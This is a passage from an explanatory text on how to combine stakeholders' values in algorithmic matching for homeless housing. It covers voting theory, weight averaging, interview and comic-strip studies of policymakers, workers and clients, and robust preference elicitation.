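- If everyone prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they place a third option.

The only methods that meet all four make one person a dictator. Whenever that person prefers X to Y, the collective ranking places X above Y, whatever everyone else thinks.

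A small change to the example, in which the providers rank C, A, B instead of C, B, A, shows how ordinary rules fail. Moving B below A raises A's Borda score from 8 to 11 and leaves C's at 8, which breaks the tie between A and C even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Pairwise majority avoids this fault, but it gives no consistent order here, because A now beats B 7–2, B beats C 6–3, and C beats A 5–4.

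The original rankings do not produce such a circle because the designs can be placed on one line, ordered by how many units group 1 gets: none, 22 or 50. Each person has a favourite point on that line and likes designs less the further they are to either side of it. Another economist, Duncan Black, showed that with an odd number of such voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival. Here that favourite is B. It may therefore be worth finding out whether people in a dispute disagree along a single scale. In many disputes they will not, since people also care about waiting times, race and the quality of the homes.

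The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their way, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

In the example, the two clients could vote for C under plurality. C would then beat A 5–4, a result the clients prefer to A winning. In the runoff, two policymakers could name B in the first round, which would eliminate A and let B beat C, the policymakers' last choice. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* because transplant centres can gain by misrepresenting their views on priorities.

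The theorem does not imply that manipulation is common or easy. For example, if providers placed B last in the Borda count to help C, the winner would be A, the design they like least.

### Averaging people's weights

A matching algorithm often needs numerical weights as well as a winning design. Designers can set them by averaging people's preference weights, which measure how much each outcome counts in a person's overall judgement. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of 26 people on six outcomes of heart allocation. The average weight was 0.37 for life years gained per donor heart and 0.10 for transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match. The second weight had a standard deviation of 0.16, so people disagreed about that outcome far more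 than the small average suggests.

Write x for the outcomes of a design and w_i for person i's weights, so that person i's utility from the design is w_i · x. With n people,

(w_1 · x + … + w_n · x) / n = ((w_1 + … + w_n) / n) · x

The left side is the average of everyone's utilities, and the right side is the design's score under the averaged weights. The design with the best score therefore also has the largest sum of utilities. An agency that averages weights is using a utilitarian rule, perhaps without realizing it.

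The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for that rule in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles, such as a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the community's preferences do too. Suppose also that the community is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the community's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His argument gives an agency a reason to average, while the algebra only shows what it is doing when it averages. The argument also rules out some other rules, for example looking only at the person with the lowest utility.

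Peter Diamond, also an economist, objected that a community might reasonably break the axioms. Suppose there is one housing unit and two clients with equal claims. The sum of utilities is the same whether the agency tosses a coin or gives the unit to the first client, but many people would think the coin toss is fairer.

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open how much each person's utility should count. Multiplying all of one client's utilities by ten would not change any of her choices, so her choices cannot show whether she cares more than an official does. To add their utilities with equal weight, the agency has to assume that their scales are comparable. That assumption lets it avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to methods that use only people's rankings and not how strongly they feel.

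Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires a common scale, and more than one is possible. Suppose an official cares only about exits, with weights of 1 for exits and 0 for equality, and a client gives each 0.5. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so a unit of exits is worth three units of equality. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead, the client's weights become 0.71 each. The averages are then 0.85 and 0.35, and a unit of exits is worth about 2.4 units of equality. A proposal to give up one unit of exits for 2.7 of equality would therefore fail on the first scale and pass on the second, even though neither person's opinion had changed.

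Both scales treat a client facing years on the street as having the same amount at stake as an official with many other concerns. This gives the two similar influence, which is defensible, but the scales do not measure which of them would gain more.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a model of each person's preferences from 18 million comparisons of driverless-car accidents made by 1.3 million people, then merged the models into one. They prove that plurality, the Borda count and other common rules all accept the same winner when applied to the merged model, which seems to make the choice of voting rule unimportant. However, the merged model gives each option one central value and treats disagreement as random variation around it. The nine people in the example are in three camps with different goals, so merging them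 into one model would settle most of the dispute before any vote.

### Voting, deliberation, vetoes and guaranteed minimums

Voting gives an answer even when people will never agree on values, and anyone can check the count. Noothigattu and colleagues also quote the argument that individuals' moral mistakes may cancel out in a large group. Random mistakes are more likely to cancel out than shared ones. If all the providers overestimate how badly a data-driven ranking would treat their clients, adding more providers will not correct the mistake.

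Voting also relies on people knowing what they want. *Democracy and representation* points out that people do not have definite preferences over all the options that affect them. Deliberation can help them form preferences and learn why others disagree. The providers who rank C first may do so on principle or because they distrust the estimates. Their ballots look the same either way, but in a discussion someone could show them the evidence for the estimates. In *Just Caring*, Leonard Fleck argues that democratic deliberation should settle limits on health care in public, where people can see rationing that otherwise goes unnoticed. But a client may hesitate to contradict the provider who manages her housing case. A discussion can also end without agreement, so it needs a voting rule to fall back on.

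A veto protects people who have a lot to lose and too few votes to prevent the loss. If each group could veto one design, the policymakers would veto C, the providers and clients would veto A, and B would remain. But if every proposal is vetoed, the existing rule stays, which favors the people who already prefer it.

Goodin describes milder devices. Supermajority rules make big changes harder and can protect a permanent minority. Submajority rules let a minority of legislators force a recorded vote, so voters can hold their representatives to account. A client panel with a similar power could not block a new matching rule, but it could make officials vote on it publicly.

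Guaranteed minimums rule out some outcomes. Goodin notes that even a democracy may not take people's lives, liberty or property without due process, and Angell and Huseby keep a set of individual rights outside the vote. A matching system could guarantee that at least a certain share of each group leaves homelessness. Because this protects people whether or not they win a vote or attend a meeting, it does the most of the four methods for people who never reach the service, provided the agency counts them when it calculates the share.

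Someone still has to choose the minimum, and small differences in it change which options remain. A minimum of 50% rules out only C, and the nine people would then choose B over A by 5–4. A minimum of 55% leaves only B. A minimum of 60% would require 25 units for group 1 and 80 for group 2, which in total is five more than the agency has.

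## What interviews and design sessions found

Unlike the nine people in the voting example, real policymakers and clients seldom have a complete ranking of designs ready, so researchers often start with open questions. Some interview people one at a time. Others run co-design sessions, in which affected people criticise and redesign a system.

Two studies of homeless services together cover the main groups. Johnston and colleagues interviewed Los Angeles policymakers about a model that no agency had yet used. For *Understanding Frontline Workers’ and Unhoused Individuals’ Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Shen and colleagues spoke to frontline workers, providers and clients in a county where software had been ranking people for housing for more than two years.

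### Thirteen policymakers and a proposed model

A contact at LAHSA helped Johnston and colleagues recruit 13 policymakers. Ten advised the agency, and three represented lead providers in particular regions. Nine of the 13 had at least ten years of professional experience.

A researcher with expertise in AI interviewed each of them over Zoom for 60 to 75 minutes. The researcher first asked how they used AI in daily life, whether they had ever thought of using it for housing decisions, and whether they expected the effect to be mostly positive, mostly negative or mixed. The researcher then showed them slides about the model described earlier, which estimates how each client would fare with each resource and assigns clients to queues.

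The slides began with outcomes that a policy could aim for, such as fewer days or fewer deaths on the street. The interviewer explained that the choice of outcome can affect fairness. If an agency houses the people most likely to die on the street, clients with serious diagnoses come first. Because doctors are less likely to diagnose various conditions in non-White patients, White clients would probably get more of the homes.

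The next slides compared the historical matches with two versions of the model, one with allocation parity across racial groups and one with outcome parity. Each version added about 300 exits from homelessness. The interviewer then described the queues and asked whether four features would improve on the current system: matching clients in order of arrival, telling them their place in line, giving them an estimated wait, and sending people with the same experiences to the same resource. The interviewer ended by repeating the question about positive or negative effects.

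| Expected effect of AI on matching | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed, leaning positive | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed | 6 | 2 |
| Mostly negative | 1 | 1 |

Johnston and colleagues write that four policymakers became more positive, but the individual answers they print show five. Three of the five ended up with a positive view, and none of those three had thought about using AI for matching before. Part of the change may have come from first hearing about the idea from someone who also showed them its benefits. Two of the researchers, Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, had helped build the model. No second group of policymakers heard a critic's account of the model, so the study cannot separate the merits of the idea from the effect of the presentation.

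The interviewer also said little about how the model makes its estimates or what it assumes, so the policymakers were reacting to promised results. Those results assume that staff follow every recommendation, but ten of the 13 wanted people to stay involved in matching. If matchers often overrule the model, the number of extra exits could be lower or higher than 300, depending on whether the matchers know something missing from the data.

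Keeping a person involved may also change less than the policymakers hoped. One of them warned that caseworkers tend to follow guidelines because they assume there is a history behind the guidelines that they don't know. Caseworkers who are stressed and short of time can end up treating a suggestion as a rule. The one policymaker who stayed negative had a more basic objection, that matching is a human connection and a computer would break it.

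Those in favour mostly hoped for less human bias and less tedious work for overworked caseworkers. Several also wanted other kinds of software. Matches often fail because a client has no social security card, or because the caseworker has changed and nobody answers. Policymakers suggested one tool to list every unit a client is eligible for and another to alert caseworkers to missing forms. An agency could build either tool without deciding who should come first, so they may be easier to agree on than a matching model. But one policymaker doubted that the agency has all the data on units and clients that such a tool would need.

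### Equal shares or equal outcomes

The policymakers disagreed about which kind of parity the model should enforce. One was more comfortable with allocation parity because they distrusted the data. If the system had historically given its resources mostly to White and Black clients, this policymaker argued, a model trained on that history could give Latino and Asian clients less than their fair share. Another criticised allocation parity because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

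The first objection is that the estimates may be unreliable. If few Latino clients received supportive housing, the model has little data on how much it helps them, and a policy that equalises predicted outcomes depends heavily on the accuracy of these estimates. Allocation parity protects a group's total share from such errors. It offers less protection within the group, because the model still uses the same estimates to choose which Latino clients get the units.

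The second objection would hold even if every estimate were perfect. If half of one group and a quarter of another could manage with a temporary rent subsidy, equal shares of supportive housing would give some units to people who need them less. To correct for this, an agency would have to measure need in each group, but Los Angeles usually measures need with the same questionnaire score whose bias prompted the debate.

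A third policymaker pointed out that some resources are harder for people of color to use than for White people. On that view, an agency could give both groups equal shares of rent subsidies and still not help them equally.

Johnston and colleagues quote one person for each side of the parity dispute and give no count, so the balance of opinion is unknown. The slides also showed both versions producing about the same number of exits, and no policymaker had to say how many exits they would give up for either kind of parity. Someone who prefers equal shares when the number of exits is unaffected might drop that preference if equal shares meant 100 fewer exits a year.

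### Telling clients their place in line

Some policymakers had mixed views about telling clients their place in line. One would want the information if homeless, but thought it somewhat dangerous to share because so many things can change a wait. Another would have loved to give clients a place and an estimated time, but could not see how the present system would allow it. Two compared the proposed queues to lines at a deli and a supermarket, but neither found the comparison reassuring. Shoppers can see the line they are in and risk little by waiting.

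Some of the worries were about how clients would behave. One policymaker thought that people who learned of a ten-year wait would be less willing to deal with the government. Another thought that people near the front might stop seeing their mental health worker because they expected to get a home anyway. Any honest estimate, whether of a long wait or a short one, would therefore raise one of these concerns. An agency could test both predictions by giving estimates to some clients and not to others, then comparing how many kept their appointments.

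The worry about broken promises is harder to answer. If an estimated date passes and the client has not been offered a home, they may stop trusting the agency, even though the date depends on construction schedules and turnover that the agency does not control. Telling clients their place in the queue without a date would avoid some of this problem. In a first-come, first-served queue, a client's place can only improve unless the agency lets someone jump ahead, as it does when a politician calls. Publishing places would let the clients harmed by this practice see it, which is a reason to publish them, though the agency might not want to.

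### Eight comic strips about Jamie

Kuo and colleagues do not name the county they studied, but the technical reports they cite come from Allegheny County. When a worker presses a button, the software pulls the client's records from the county's data warehouse. It then makes the three predictions described earlier for Allegheny County, assuming the client stays homeless, and produces a score from 1 to 10. The worker puts the client on the waiting lists for that score.

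The county had previously used a time-consuming questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the client had exchanged sex for money. The county worried about inaccurate answers and about making people relive bad experiences. It kept an adapted version for clients with less than 90 days of records and for cases in which a worker thinks the score is wrong. In rare cases, workers can also ask to move someone up.

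Kuo and colleagues needed to discuss all this with people who may have trouble reading and know nothing about machine learning, so they used comicboarding, in which participants complete a partly drawn comic strip. Their eight strips follow Jamie, a homeless person of unspecified gender, and each covers one stage of building an AI system. The opening panels tell the story so far, and a blank panel with a question follows. A final panel, hidden until the participant has answered, shows what the county actually does.

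| Stage | Question in the blank panel | What the last panel reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | How should the county prioritise housing applicants? | A computer advises staff on who would come to most harm without housing |
| Data curation | What personal information should the computer consider? | Information from ten domains, without race |
| Model definition | Which difficult situations should count? | Psychiatric admissions, jail bookings, four or more emergency visits |
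| Training | How might the computer get things wrong? | Its predictions for 4,000 past clients are fairly accurate |
| Testing | What would success mean? | A scientist checks accuracy and fairness and finds the tool better than the old one |
| Deployment | How should the county use the scores? | People at higher risk go ahead of Jamie on the waiting list |
| Feedback | How else could the county hear from Jamie? | A phone number for comments, and independent researchers |
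| Problem formulation | How else could the computer help homeless people? | Nothing: the panel stays open |

Problem formulation normally comes first in a project, but Kuo and colleagues put it last so that participants would understand the existing tool before proposing alternatives.

The 21 participants were four county outreach workers, five people from non-profit providers, and 12 current or former clients, five of whom were homeless at the time. Each met the researchers alone, for 108 minutes on average. After a participant answered a strip's question, the researchers showed a few anonymous answers from the other groups and asked for a reaction before revealing the last panel. A client could therefore reject a county worker's opinion without doing so in front of someone with influence over the client's housing. Participants could also talk about Jamie's troubles without bringing up their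 own.

The researchers chose which answers to pass on to later participants, and the first people they met had fewer answers to react to than the last. If three participants raise the same objection, two of them may have just read it in someone else's answer. The study is therefore good evidence of which objections people in each group can raise and find reasonable, but weaker evidence of how many would have thought of them alone.

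### Cost to institutions or harm to people

The strip on model definition drew one of the sharpest objections. A former client thought the county was trying to prioritise people who cause problems for others over people who are "suffering internally". A provider said psychiatric admissions and similar events are expensive, and suspected the tool measured cost to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

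This does not show that the county set out to save money. A night in jail is usually bad for the person as well as for the budget, and the provider conceded that these might be the best measures available. But all three events require an institution to take someone in, so the tool cannot learn from harm that no institution records. A county worker gave the example of someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The person's health has probably worsened, but it looks better in the records. A street medicine provider worried most about people who eat out of garbage cans and never enter a psychiatric hospital. Emergency room visits can also make someone's health look worse than it is, since some people go mainly to get out of the cold.

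Participants explained why some people avoid hospitals and so have thin records. One former client, in too much pain to move properly, left after staff had searched him three times for drugs. Another participant said that doctors missed her cancer because they assumed she had come for free opioids. Participants said records are also thin for patients of free clinics that keep no files, young adults, and victims of domestic violence who give false details so that an abuser cannot find them. One provider thought that a 25-year-old woman, newly homeless and alone on the street, would score near the bottom, although she was in far more danger than someone with years of experience there.

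These are examples that Kuo and colleagues collected, so they don't show how often the tool goes wrong. The county could find out by checking how many people with low scores die or are assaulted while they wait. The objection to the choice of outcomes would still apply even if the predictions were accurate, because a tool that predicts jail bookings very well may still be predicting the wrong thing.

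Participants also questioned how the county judges the tool. The strip on testing shows that the tool beats the old one on accuracy and fairness, and a county worker asked, "Whose version of better is that?" A provider proposed asking whether the people who went through the system kept their homes and found satisfying work. By that standard, a failure could be partly due to what the county offers rather than to the score. One worker said that some clients with the maximum score of 10 had been placed in rapid rehousing, which provides lighter support, because more of it was available, and that some had suffered trauma there.

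### Whether race should count

When participants learned from the strips that the tool ignores race, they disagreed about whether it should. One provider asked how the county could call a system equitable if it does not consider race, given the discrimination Black people face every day. Several homeless participants wanted the process to ignore demographics. One of them, who identified as African American, did not think race was a big deal because "everybody has their battles".

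The two sides may have had different proposals in mind. A county could add race to the model's inputs to predict emergency visits more accurately, or it could adjust the final ranking to narrow a gap between groups. The provider's argument supports adjusting the ranking more clearly than adding race as an input. If Black clients avoid hospitals because of how hospitals treat them, adding race to a model that predicts hospital visits could even lower Black clients' scores.

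The homeless participants may not have known that an agency can reduce outcome gaps further by using group membership, as Jo and colleagues showed. Some people would accept larger gaps in return for a rule that ignores group membership. Others might change their minds if they saw the numbers, which the strips did not include.

### Whether to rank people at all

Some participants rejected the idea of prioritising. They called housing a right or a survival need, and one homeless participant asked what more the county had to hear before it found a person "important enough to live somewhere". They wanted the county to provide more homes or prevent homelessness.

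No matching rule can meet that demand, because it is about the budget. According to the county's figures, the units that become free can serve fewer than half of the people who are homeless. That leaves more than a thousand people a year without one, and somebody has to decide who gets a unit. An agency that asks only how to rank people will not hear the demand, or will record it as off topic.

Other comments attacked ranking but amounted to proposals for a different ranking. One participant argued that the county could end homelessness more effectively if it took in people who had just lost their homes, before they had to survive on the street. A provider complained that the present rule makes people stay outside until they have experienced "the real depth of the traumas" of living there. Both would rank newly homeless people higher than the tool does. A county worker suggested two separate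 paths, one for the most vulnerable and one for fairly stable people who need only a little help. This would replace the strict hierarchy described earlier with fixed shares, and someone would have to choose the shares.

The county workers doubted that this score put the right people at the top of the list, but they did not object to prioritizing some people over others. One said that the more vulnerable should ideally rise to the top.

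### What frontline workers do with a score they distrust

County workers told Kuo and colleagues that they did not know how the tool weighed its data. One reported that the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". The county discouraged workers from running the questionnaire version, so they had few options when they disagreed with a score. One worker described a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored three. The worker could still file a request on his behalf, but this took a lot of effort, and a client with a less determined worker would have stayed at three.

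Participants wanted workers to have the final say, with training on when to trust the score. The existing alternative, a questionnaire, is not an obvious model for this. One client said they got in by being "a really good test taker".

Staff also worked around the older tools. For *Street-Level Realities of Data Practices in Homeless Services Provision*, Karusala, Wilson and colleagues (2019) interviewed policymakers and providers about a questionnaire like the VI-SPDAT. According to *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), the study found that workers would sometimes assess a client again to justify a match when the score did not fit their own view of the client's vulnerability. It also found that staff did not feel they could use such tools with integrity, according to *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions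 in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025). If workers adjust answers to fit a decision they have already made, the database records their judgment as the client's answers. A model trained on those answers partly learns to imitate the workers, and nobody reading the data could tell which scores they had adjusted.

Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Failure Cards*, set out to find such workarounds. (This is not the team that built the Los Angeles model.) They studied the same tool as Kuo and colleagues. Two service providers who were co-authors collected 45 cases in which people believed the tool had harmed someone. The team sorted these into seven kinds of failure and drew a comic strip about each, with invented characters. One character, Charlie, refuses mental health care after bad experiences with institutions and gets a low score as a result. The team then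 asked 22 people what they already did about such failures and what they would change. Eleven had been homeless, eight were frontline workers or providers, and three were policy advocates. The team spoke to them mostly in small workshops that kept these groups apart.

Workers described several tactics. One would talk through a person's life instead of asking directly about domestic violence, because people who first say no may later realise that they were abused. Some brought up scores they doubted at regular case conferences, where staff discuss a few clients together. A small group had written its own assessment form, with questions designed to reveal dangers such as overdoses that never lead to a hospital visit. When a client did not qualify, one worker preferred to say that too many people were waiting. This is kinder than a bare rejection, but the client does not learn that a score was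 the reason and so does not know to dispute it.

Participants in these workshops often asked for practical changes. One worker wanted the tool to use records from street medicine teams, which already document their patients. Policy advocates wanted regular audits and asked that the county contact clients when their circumstances might have changed, instead of waiting for them to call. One provider doubted that a home was always safer than the street, because people with severe addictions can face a higher risk of overdose when they live alone with nobody to look out for them. This provider wanted other forms of housing rather than a change to the order of the queue.

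In Toronto, Moon and colleagues studied how frontline workers collect the data. They interviewed 31 staff at eight services and observed 21 staff for about 60 hours. The workers had three aims that sometimes conflicted: to match clients with help, to respect their privacy and choices, and to record their identities so that the city could track whether it served groups fairly.

For privacy reasons, a Toronto shelter cannot see what a client told another shelter. Staff liked this because it gives people a fresh start and stops a shelter from turning away someone with a difficult file. But it also means that clients must answer the same questions repeatedly, often when they are exhausted and want only a bed. One angry White client, asked his race yet again, said he was Black. Workers learn to record what clients tell them, so the database can list one person under several races. Another client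 had come straight from hospital and struggled with the stairs, but reported no medical issues. The worker recorded that answer, expecting a colleague to return to the question once the client felt more at ease.

These are defensible ways to treat people, but they make the data worse for checking racial parity or predicting health needs. An agency that wants accurate group statistics and also wants to respect what clients say about themselves may have to accept larger margins of error in its fairness figures.

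Masrani and colleagues spent 18 months at a large Calgary shelter designing software with the staff committee that reviews serious bans from the building. A ban can leave someone outside in dangerous cold, and the staff were reluctant to hand these decisions to a data system. The researchers and staff built an interface for looking through the shelter's records during meetings, which leaves the decision with the committee. Staff views on bans ranged from never using them to following the rules strictly, so an automated rule would have had to favor some of these views over others.

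### Asking whether the tool should exist

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all, which most earlier studies had not asked. In child welfare, such tools mostly help workers decide which families to investigate. The team held seven online workshops with 35 people, mainly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. Some participants were both. Two workshops were for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run them.

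Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Opinions hardly changed between the surveys before and after the workshops, so the discussion probably did not create the opposition. Recruitment may have contributed. More than a third of the participants came through the parents' organisation, and 26 did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, with or without software.

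Their alternatives included giving the money directly to families, lowering caseloads, and using the data to evaluate agencies rather than families. One former foster child who now ran a private agency argued that six open cases on a family mean the system failed to help six times, and are not evidence about the parents. A housing agency could read its own records the same way, since a client who looks like a bad risk after three failed placements may have been given bad placements.

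Ten participants said that the tools should not use demographics or zip codes. Homeless participants told Kuo and colleagues something similar, but a high score in their case can lead to housing, whereas in child welfare it can lead to an investigation. Parents feared that using a neighbourhood as evidence would justify suspicion of poor and Black families. That fear does not directly apply to a rule that would use race to give more homes to a group with worse outcomes.

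Some participants wanted predictive tools to direct help, such as childcare or housing, to families who need it. Others feared that any help connected to the agency would expose families to more surveillance. Homeless clients with children could face the same risk when they apply for a home if the housing agency shares data with child protection.

Parents and workers agreed with each other more than Stapleton and colleagues had expected, and a person's role was a poor guide to their opinion. In one workshop, all four participants worked in child welfare and favoured abolishing the system, though two of them would have kept the tools while abolishing the agencies. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead.

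Because the team worked independently of any agency, it could ask whether the tools should exist at all, but no agency had a reason to act on the answers. Despite this independence, one participant suspected that the tools' inventors were behind the study, to learn how to overcome objections.

### Comparing the groups

The table compares the Los Angeles policymakers with the three groups in Allegheny County. Each entry reports what one or more people in a group said, and few entries give a count for the whole group.

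| | Policymakers | County workers | Providers | Current and former clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Johnston and colleagues | Kuo and colleagues | Kuo and colleagues | Kuo and colleagues |
| People | 13 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| What they saw | Predicted gains from a proposed model | The design of a tool in use | The design of a tool in use | The design of a tool in use |
| Main aim | Faster matching with less human bias | Help for the most vulnerable, and a separate path for people who need less | Less harm to people, lasting homes, satisfying work | Homes for all, or help as soon as people become homeless |
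| Race | Split over which kind of parity to enforce | No clear position | One wanted the tool to consider it | Several wanted it left out |
| Human role | Staff decide, with AI as a further resource | More freedom to depart from the score | Trained staff make the final decision | More human involvement in the scores |
| Other uses of data | Checking eligibility, finding missing forms | Sparing clients from telling their story repeatedly | A better client database | Connecting people to other services |

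Policymakers were more positive about AI than clients in this table, perhaps because the two groups were shown different things. The policymakers saw charts in which a model housed people more successfully, while the clients saw which events a real tool counts and which it misses. Tang, Zhi and colleagues explained the same tool to their participants, then showed them seven strips about its failures and cards that suggested remedies. If clients had seen the charts and policymakers had spent almost two hours with Jamie, the gap might have narrowed or even reversed.

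The row on race has the same problem. The interviewer in Los Angeles asked policymakers to react to two ways of equalising results across racial groups, so they argued about which was better. Nobody asked them whether race should count at all. Participants in Allegheny read in the strips that race did not count, and they argued about that.

Agreement between groups is more convincing when they were given such different prompts. People who had just seen a model's benefits and people who had just seen a tool's flaws both wanted a person to stay in charge. Both groups also wanted software that finds services and spares people paperwork. Stapleton and colleagues' participants were discussing another field and were mostly hostile to the tools. They also opposed full automation, although one asked whether letting a caseworker override the tool would just bring bias back in.

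The samples are so small that one person can change a group's apparent view. The four county workers all came from one outreach unit, whose supervisor passed the invitation to them, so the table can't show what county workers in general want.

Recruitment also affected who took part. Kuo and colleagues reached clients through county workers and providers who already knew them, which was sensible because these clients had good reasons to distrust strangers. This approach probably missed people who avoid services altogether, whom participants said the tool also overlooks. Tang, Zhi and colleagues recruited through churches instead and may have reached some people the county had not. In Los Angeles, all 13 policymakers already had a role in the system, which would have excluded any official who had quit over the matching rules.

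Some questions went to only one group. Los Angeles policymakers, two of whom had been homeless, debated at length whether clients should know their place in line, but nobody in these studies put that question to the people waiting. The closest evidence comes from a client in Allegheny who decided to send the county up-to-date medical documents because they had learned from the strips how the score works.

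## Learning what people value from a series of choices

The Los Angeles policymakers never had to say how many exits from homelessness they would give up for equal shares or equal outcomes. Most people would struggle to name a number but would find it easier to say which of two policies is better. A researcher can work out how much weight people give each goal from enough of these comparisons, much as market researchers work out what buyers want from a product.

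### From answers to weights

Suppose an official judges policies only by exits and by equity between groups, and scores each on a scale from 0 to 1. If w is her weight on exits and 1 − w her weight on equity, a policy with exits e and equity q has the utility

u = w × e + (1 − w) × q

With J outcomes, the formula becomes

u(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_J x_J

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. This is a linear utility function, which means that an extra point on an outcome is worth the same however good or bad the policy already is.

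The official first compares a policy that scores 0.8 on exits and 0.3 on equity, or (0.8, 0.3) for short, with one that scores (0.5, 0.7). She prefers the first, so

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w)

She gains 0.3 in exits and loses 0.4 in equity. For that to be worth it, 0.3w must exceed 0.4(1 − w), so w must be above 0.4/0.7, or 0.571. Next she prefers (0.6, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2), giving up 0.2 in exits to gain 0.7 in equity, so w must be below 0.7/0.9, or 0.778. Her two answers have narrowed w from anything between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.2 wide.

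The next question should split that range. She could compare (0.70, 0.40) with (0.57, 0.67). The first policy has 0.13 more exits and 0.27 less equity, so she will prefer it only if w is above 0.27/0.40, or 0.675. That is close to the middle of the range, so either answer removes about half of the remaining weights. Asking her to compare (0.9, 0.5) with (0.6, 0.6) would reveal nothing new, because anyone with a weight above 0.25 prefers the first policy, and her earlier answers already show that her weight is higher than that. If the official made no mistakes, ten questions that each halved the range would narrow w to a range about 0.001 wide.

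The more outcomes there are, the more questions it takes to learn how someone weighs them. With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part of it on one side of a straight line. With seventeen, they form a sixteen-dimensional shape, and much of it will remain after ten questions.

A weight also means little without its scale. Suppose the score for exits runs from 0 when 55% of clients leave homelessness to 1 when 65% do, and the score for equity runs from 0 when the gap between groups is 20 percentage points to 1 when there is no gap. If w, the weight on exits, is 0.7 and the weight on equity is 0.3, one more percentage point of exits is worth 0.07, and closing the gap by one point is worth 0.015. If the scale for exits ran from 0% to 100% instead, an official with the same opinions would have a weight of about 0.96 on exits.

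Some opinions don't fit any set of weights. For example, someone might insist on an equity score of at least 0.3 and otherwise want as many exits as possible. He would choose (0.5, 0.35) over (0.9, 0.25), which implies a w below 0.2, but also (0.9, 0.35) over (0.5, 0.9), which implies a w above 0.579. Both choices are sensible and follow from the kind of guaranteed minimum discussed earlier, but a linear model has to treat one of them as a mistake.

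In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who decide in ways that the model used to learn their preferences does not allow for. Carefully chosen questions did better than random ones when people's answers were only slightly noisy, but only about as well when the mismatch between the people and the model was large. So the choice of model can matter more than the choice of questions.

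### A method for choosing among housing policies

An agency usually needs to know an official's weights only well enough to pick a good policy. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) designed the method in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* for that purpose, with LAHSA in mind. The USC Center for AI in Society's project page, *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions*, describes the question as how much efficiency people would sacrifice for fairness or transparency.

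Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 candidate policies for Los Angeles. Each is a short decision tree that sorts clients by characteristics such as their VI-SPDAT answers and gives the clients in each branch a set chance of supportive housing, rapid rehousing or services only. Seventeen attributes describe each policy. One is the share of clients still housed after a year, two measure how simple the tree is, and the other fourteen concern fairness by race, gender and age, such as the outcome of the worst-off racial group. The team estimated the outcomes from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 communities.

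The official sees two policies at a time and says which she prefers, or that she is indifferent. The method keeps track of every set of weights that could explain her answers. People contradict themselves, though, so it allows for some error. If she prefers policy A to policy B on question k, the method concludes only that

u(A) − u(B) ≥ −ε_k

where ε_k is the size of her slip on that question. The slips on all the questions together may not exceed a budget, Γ.

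With a budget of zero, the two answers in the earlier example put w between 0.571 and 0.778, and a budget of 0.05 widens the range to between 0.5 and 0.833. Now suppose the official also prefers (0.7, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), which implies a w above 0.8. With a budget of zero, no weight fits all three answers. With a budget of 0.05, any w between 0.7 and 0.833 does. A budget this small can account for a wrong answer when two policies are nearly tied, but not for the reversal of a strong preference. Vayanos and colleagues choose the budget based on how noisy they expect the answers to be, and in their simulations a wrong guess about the noise did little harm.

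Once the questions run out, the method has to recommend a policy although many weights are still possible. One option is to choose the policy with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest utility under any remaining weights is highest:

max over policies x of (min over possible weights w of w · x)

Another is to keep regret small, where regret is the utility the official loses by not getting her best policy. The two can conflict. Suppose w lies between 0.571 and 0.778 and there are two policies, P and Q.

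| Policy | Utility if w is 0.571 | Utility if w is 0.778 | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.9, 0.3) | 0.643 | 0.767 | 0.007 |
| Q (0.65, 0.65) | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.117 |

Q's worst case is better than P's by less than 0.01, but P has far less potential for regret, and most officials would probably find P more reasonable. For the housing policies, Vayanos and colleagues used regret because it usually gives less cautious recommendations.

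To choose each question, the method works out what it would recommend after every possible answer and how bad that recommendation could turn out to be. It then asks the question for which the worst of these outcomes is least bad. In the example, a question that splits the range at 0.675 could still leave it unclear whether P or Q is better for the official. Asking her to compare P and Q directly resolves this, because Q is better for her if w is below 0.583 and P is better if it is above. With two policies, this question is easy to find without an algorithm, but 25 policies make 300 possible pairs.

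Vayanos and colleagues prove that when the worst-case criterion is applied to utility instead of regret, asking questions would never improve the guarantee if an agency could adopt any blend of its candidate policies. Some blend already does as well as possible against the least favourable weights, and the official might have exactly those weights. By this standard, questions are useful only because the agency has to pick from a fixed list.

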